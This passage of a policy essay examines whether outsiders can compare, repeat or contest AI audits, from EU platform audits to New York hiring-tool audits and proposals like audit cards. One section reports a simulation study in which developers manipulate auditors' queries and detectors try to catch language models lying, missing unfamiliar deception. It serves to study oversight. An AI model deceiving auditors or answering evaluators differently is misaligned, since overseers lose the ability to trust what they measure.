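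Some of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act show how misleading a verdict can be on its own. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the public reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act requires platforms that offer several options for their recommendations to let users switch between them. EY reported that it had checked whether switching changed the recommendations on YouTube. For Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the switch was available and easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether switching had the right effect on TikTok throughout the audit period.

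In these four reports, TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits. The other platforms got positive conclusions, although their systems were about as hard to test. A reader who saw only the conclusions would think TikTok had done worse, but its auditor may just have been more candid. Four reports can't establish a general pattern, and the confidential annexes may describe further tests.

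Repeating an audit takes the operational detail of every layer, plus things that no method document can supply, such as the same version of the system, computing power and money. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which government AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, so they knew part of the method very well. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models, so its help in writing the test doesn't show that it could have repeated the test alone.

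An easier way to repeat an audit is to recalculate the result from the auditor's own data. This catches arithmetic mistakes, but not a badly chosen sample.

To contest an audit's conclusion, an outsider mainly needs the scope, the results, the threshold and the grading rule, and often doesn't need the test items. Readers of Eticas's paper, for example, don't have to see any prompts to object that its cut-off for leaks is too high. An outsider can also use a counterexample, since one confirmed leak disproves an auditor's claim that a chatbot never reveals customers' addresses. This doesn't work if the auditor reports only that the chatbot "passed", because the auditor can reply that leaks are rarer than a threshold nobody else has seen.

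An outsider who objects to an audit also needs someone to hear the objection. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a panel of other evaluators review disputed technical findings, but the disputes they describe are between the evaluator and the company. A job applicant who thought an audit was too lenient would have to persuade a regulator, a court or a journalist.

### What the public documents allow

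The table applies these distinctions to the documents that the public can read or, in California's case, will be able to read.

| Public document | Compare | Repeat | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA's report on HireVue | No, because it gives no measured results | No | HireVue's publicity, but hardly ORCAA's own conclusion |
| Academic audit of pymetrics | Yes, with other audits that use impact ratios | Only with the company's code and data | Yes, from the published ratios and method |
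| New York bias audits | Yes, if the underlying data are similar | The arithmetic at most | Low ratios are visible, but no ratio counts as a failure |
| EU platform audits | Verdicts, but the tests only sometimes | No | Companies' benchmarks, but seldom the auditor's judgement |
| Eticas's grading of GPT-4 | Yes, with tests run under the same conditions | Not since OpenAI withdrew the model | Yes, from the published rates and cut-offs |
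| Hugging Face investigation | Only with OpenAI's own report | No, because OpenAI holds the transcripts | Partly, because redactions hide some evidence |
| California's auditor registry, from 2029 | Auditors' stated standards, but no results | No | No, because only the client has to receive the report |

None of these documents would let an outsider repeat the whole audit, but the obstacles differ. ORCAA did not publish its criteria, and doing so would help. The academics who audited pymetrics published most of their method, but outsiders mainly lack the company's code and data, so more openness from the auditors would achieve little without the company's cooperation. Among the earlier cases, outsiders systematically repeated the auditors' work only for Gujarat's pollution audits, and they had the regulator's backing.

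Audits are easiest to compare in New York, where the city chose the metric. Even there, Gerchick and five colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year finding audits and extracting the figures. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, and one report disappeared from its website before they had saved a proper copy. They have since published their data and code, so other researchers can compare the results without repeating the search.

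Outsiders can contest an audit's conclusion more easily when the auditor publishes both a result and the standard it had to meet, which matters more than how much the auditor publishes overall. The New York summaries contain results but no standard. The EU reports often contain a verdict and the company's benchmark, but neither a measured result nor the auditor's own cut-off. The pymetrics study and Eticas's example give both a result and a standard, so they are the easiest to contest.

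### Testing a system without the company's help

Outsiders can also test the system themselves. Anyone with an account can do this with a social network or a public chatbot. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. On accounts that had never posted a comment, 34% of videos carried the explanation "You commented on similar videos". The researchers knew what the accounts had done, so they could tell that the explanation was false without seeing TikTok's code. But some of the explanatory features later disappeared from the app, so outside tests can become impossible to repeat too.

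Hiring software is harder for outsiders to access because it sits behind an employer's application form. An applicant usually gets one attempt and never sees a score.

Black-box access means testing a system only through its inputs and outputs. In 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that rigorous audits need more than this. The same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argued that an audit needs at least black-box access, because such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, however that system works inside. Both positions can be right, since the minimum may not be enough. But a regulator can't learn from either how much an auditor gains from seeing more, or whether extra queries could make up for seeing less.

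### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in November 2026. They simulated three kinds of audit and varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. They trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. The lowest level of access showed only the model's answer, the next added its raw score or word probabilities, and higher levels added the activity of its internal layers. The researchers ran every combination 64 times.

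In the fairness audit, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, models that sort cases into two classes, and designed them to have gaps of different sizes. The auditor made 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large auditor network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

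An auditor who can see a hiring tool's outputs can calculate the gap between two groups' average pass rates. Suppose the tool passes about half of the applicants in each group. The margin of error for the gap is about 20 percentage points with 50 applicants per group, and about 4 with 1,000 per group. An outsider checking the tool for bias therefore needs many applicants' results, along with their race and sex, more than the source code.

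The second audit looked for manipulation, in which a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and up to 1,400 queries per model. They scored the auditor on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made and however large its network was. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the auditor's score, the last internal layer added 0.06 and the first internal layer another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing, and queries beyond about 100 helped little.

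Even with full access, the average was only about 0.69, which is a bad sign for anyone who has to rely on outputs alone. A company that recognises an auditor's queries could also give better answers to them, and the auditor could not tell from the answers that this had happened. Outsiders who use ordinary accounts have some protection, because the company would first have to recognise them.

The third audit was meant to detect whether a language model was lying, and used four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from one internal layer. With 100 transcripts and one layer, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no layers (0.90). With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. But even with full access and all the data, the auditor's score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds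 of lies it had not trained on, and extra data sometimes made it worse. An auditor could therefore get everything it asked for from a company and still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception.

These were simulations, and they made the auditor's job easier. The classifiers had only five inputs and learned from made-up data. In the fairness task, the auditor trained on 1,155 models whose true gaps the researchers already knew, whereas a real auditor may have one model and no known gaps to learn from. The paper's main charts show the best of the 64 runs, but a real auditor could not choose the best run. In other ways the figures may be too pessimistic, because a better method could get more out of the same resources.

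Goyal and colleagues also caution that three tasks cannot represent all audits. Their study does not address whether an auditor has chosen the right groups or a sensible threshold. Still, it is good evidence against a single access rule for every audit. If a company refuses to show its model's internals, an auditor checking for bias can reasonably accept more queries instead, but an auditor checking for manipulation should not.

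### Which audits lead to changes

An accurate audit may still change nothing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which audits have consequences. They collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and reviewed public material from journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, law firms and consultancies. They deliberately used a broad definition of consequences, counting any documented change to the system, the audited organisation or the institutions around it, including news coverage of a neglected harm. They looked for evidence of these changes in the audit reports and related news stories.

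They concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also contributed to a legal settlement that made Facebook stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. Regulators could impose penalties directly, as Britain's data protection regulator did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

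The effects of academic audits were often unclear, at least when the audits were published. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, was an exception because it led to improvements in the products.

Birhane and colleagues looked at three consultancies, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, and found little information about how they work. They found no clear impact from Eticas or BABL AI. They credited ORCAA with indirectly influencing a White House document about AI ethics, and noted that HireVue had announced changes after ORCAA audited it.

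The comparison favours people who work in public, because a fault that a consultancy persuades a client to fix before release doesn't become a news story. ORCAA's audit changed how HireVue's software handles very short answers, and the public knows this only because HireVue released the report. The study shows that the audit firms have given outsiders little evidence that their audits do any good. It can't establish that a typical newspaper investigation achieves more than a typical commercial audit, partly because Birhane and colleagues chose two of the most prominent news outlets and did not calculate what share of each group's audits led to a change.

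According to the paper, audits tended to have more effect when they named a specific target and made specific demands. Birhane and colleagues write that critics found ORCAA's audit of HireVue too general to support any particular demand. The auditor's relationship with the people affected also mattered, and a commercial auditor works for the company it audits.

Outsiders can't fully replace commercial auditors. Journalists choose a few important targets and can't realistically examine every employer's hiring software each year. They also rarely see unreleased models or internal records. But they can investigate an organization that never agreed to an audit and publish unwelcome results without its permission.

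### Audit cards

Some remedies would help outsiders without making audit firms give up their test questions. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary of the circumstances of an evaluation. It would cover six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and when the findings will go out of date
- how they did it
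- what access, time, computing power and money they had
- who chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

For each subject, auditors would also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. They could redact sensitive details.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 frontier AI evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on what they disclosed. Only three gave any information about how the auditors were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and that information was mostly about people hired for comparison tests. Seven described the auditors' access and resources. Four disclosed whether anyone had reviewed the report before publication, and none specified when its findings would expire.

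The sample includes developers' reports on their own models as well as outside evaluations, so it is not a survey of audit firms. The researchers also scored what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were. Still, most of the missing facts have nothing to do with trade secrets. An evaluator can disclose who paid and how many days the work took without revealing any prompts.

Audit cards would mainly help readers compare and contest audits. A reader could see that one evaluator had two days and another had two months. The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues would condense some of the same information into one rating. Neither would let anyone repeat an audit, and an auditor could fill in a card dishonestly. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the extra paperwork could burden small organisations.

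### Tiered reports and researcher access

As another remedy, Kalkar and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of a report. Regulators and courts would get the full findings. Businesses that use another company's model would learn how it performs in their own setting, but not the developer's secrets. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

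Requiring such a statement would have made it harder for HireVue to describe a narrow audit as representative. But the "overall result" could still be reported as a pass with no details. Readers would also need the main measured results and their thresholds to contest the verdict.

The Digital Services Act also lets vetted researchers request data directly from very large platforms if the request is necessary for their research and proportionate to it. The platform may propose other data or another means of access, and the researchers may have to work in a secure environment that limits copying. They could use this access to check an auditor's claim about a platform even if the auditor's method stayed secret.

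The right covers only the very large services under the Act, so it doesn't help anyone studying an employer's hiring software. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee usable data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditor general audited an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency. The agency relied on an outside software company to answer data requests and failed to provide credible and complete data in time. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who test AI models without a legal right to do so risk legal threats or losing their access.

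### When nobody can act on the information

One objection to all of these remedies is that disclosure changes little if its readers can't act on it. The best evidence for this comes from New York's law. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises a study of the law that the organisation helped conduct, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. Applicants who do find a low impact ratio can do little except skip the job, which hurts them more than the employer, or complain to an agency that has rarely acted on its own initiative.

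Experts also have trouble using the reports. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on AI evaluations or related policy. The interviewees said that other auditors use the reports more than policymakers, who lack the time and technical background and often read only for the main points. Ten interviews are a small sample, but the finding is plausible because the reports can run to hundreds of pages.

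Disclosure can also do harm if it reassures people without giving them anything to check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. It adds that New York's law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed how employers behave.

The objection is right about applicants, but other people read the audits too. Gerchick and colleagues used the posted summaries to show how often missing data could change a result. The state Comptroller's staff found potential violations that the city's own agency had missed. Neither group could have done this if the audits had been private. Both had time and expertise that an applicant lacks, and the Comptroller could also demand a reply from the agency.

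A plain-language summary on an employer's careers page is meant for applicants, who can do little with it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing audits in a central archive, in a standard format that computers can read. Few applicants would open it, but a researcher or regulator could use it to compare every audit in the city and decide which employers to investigate.
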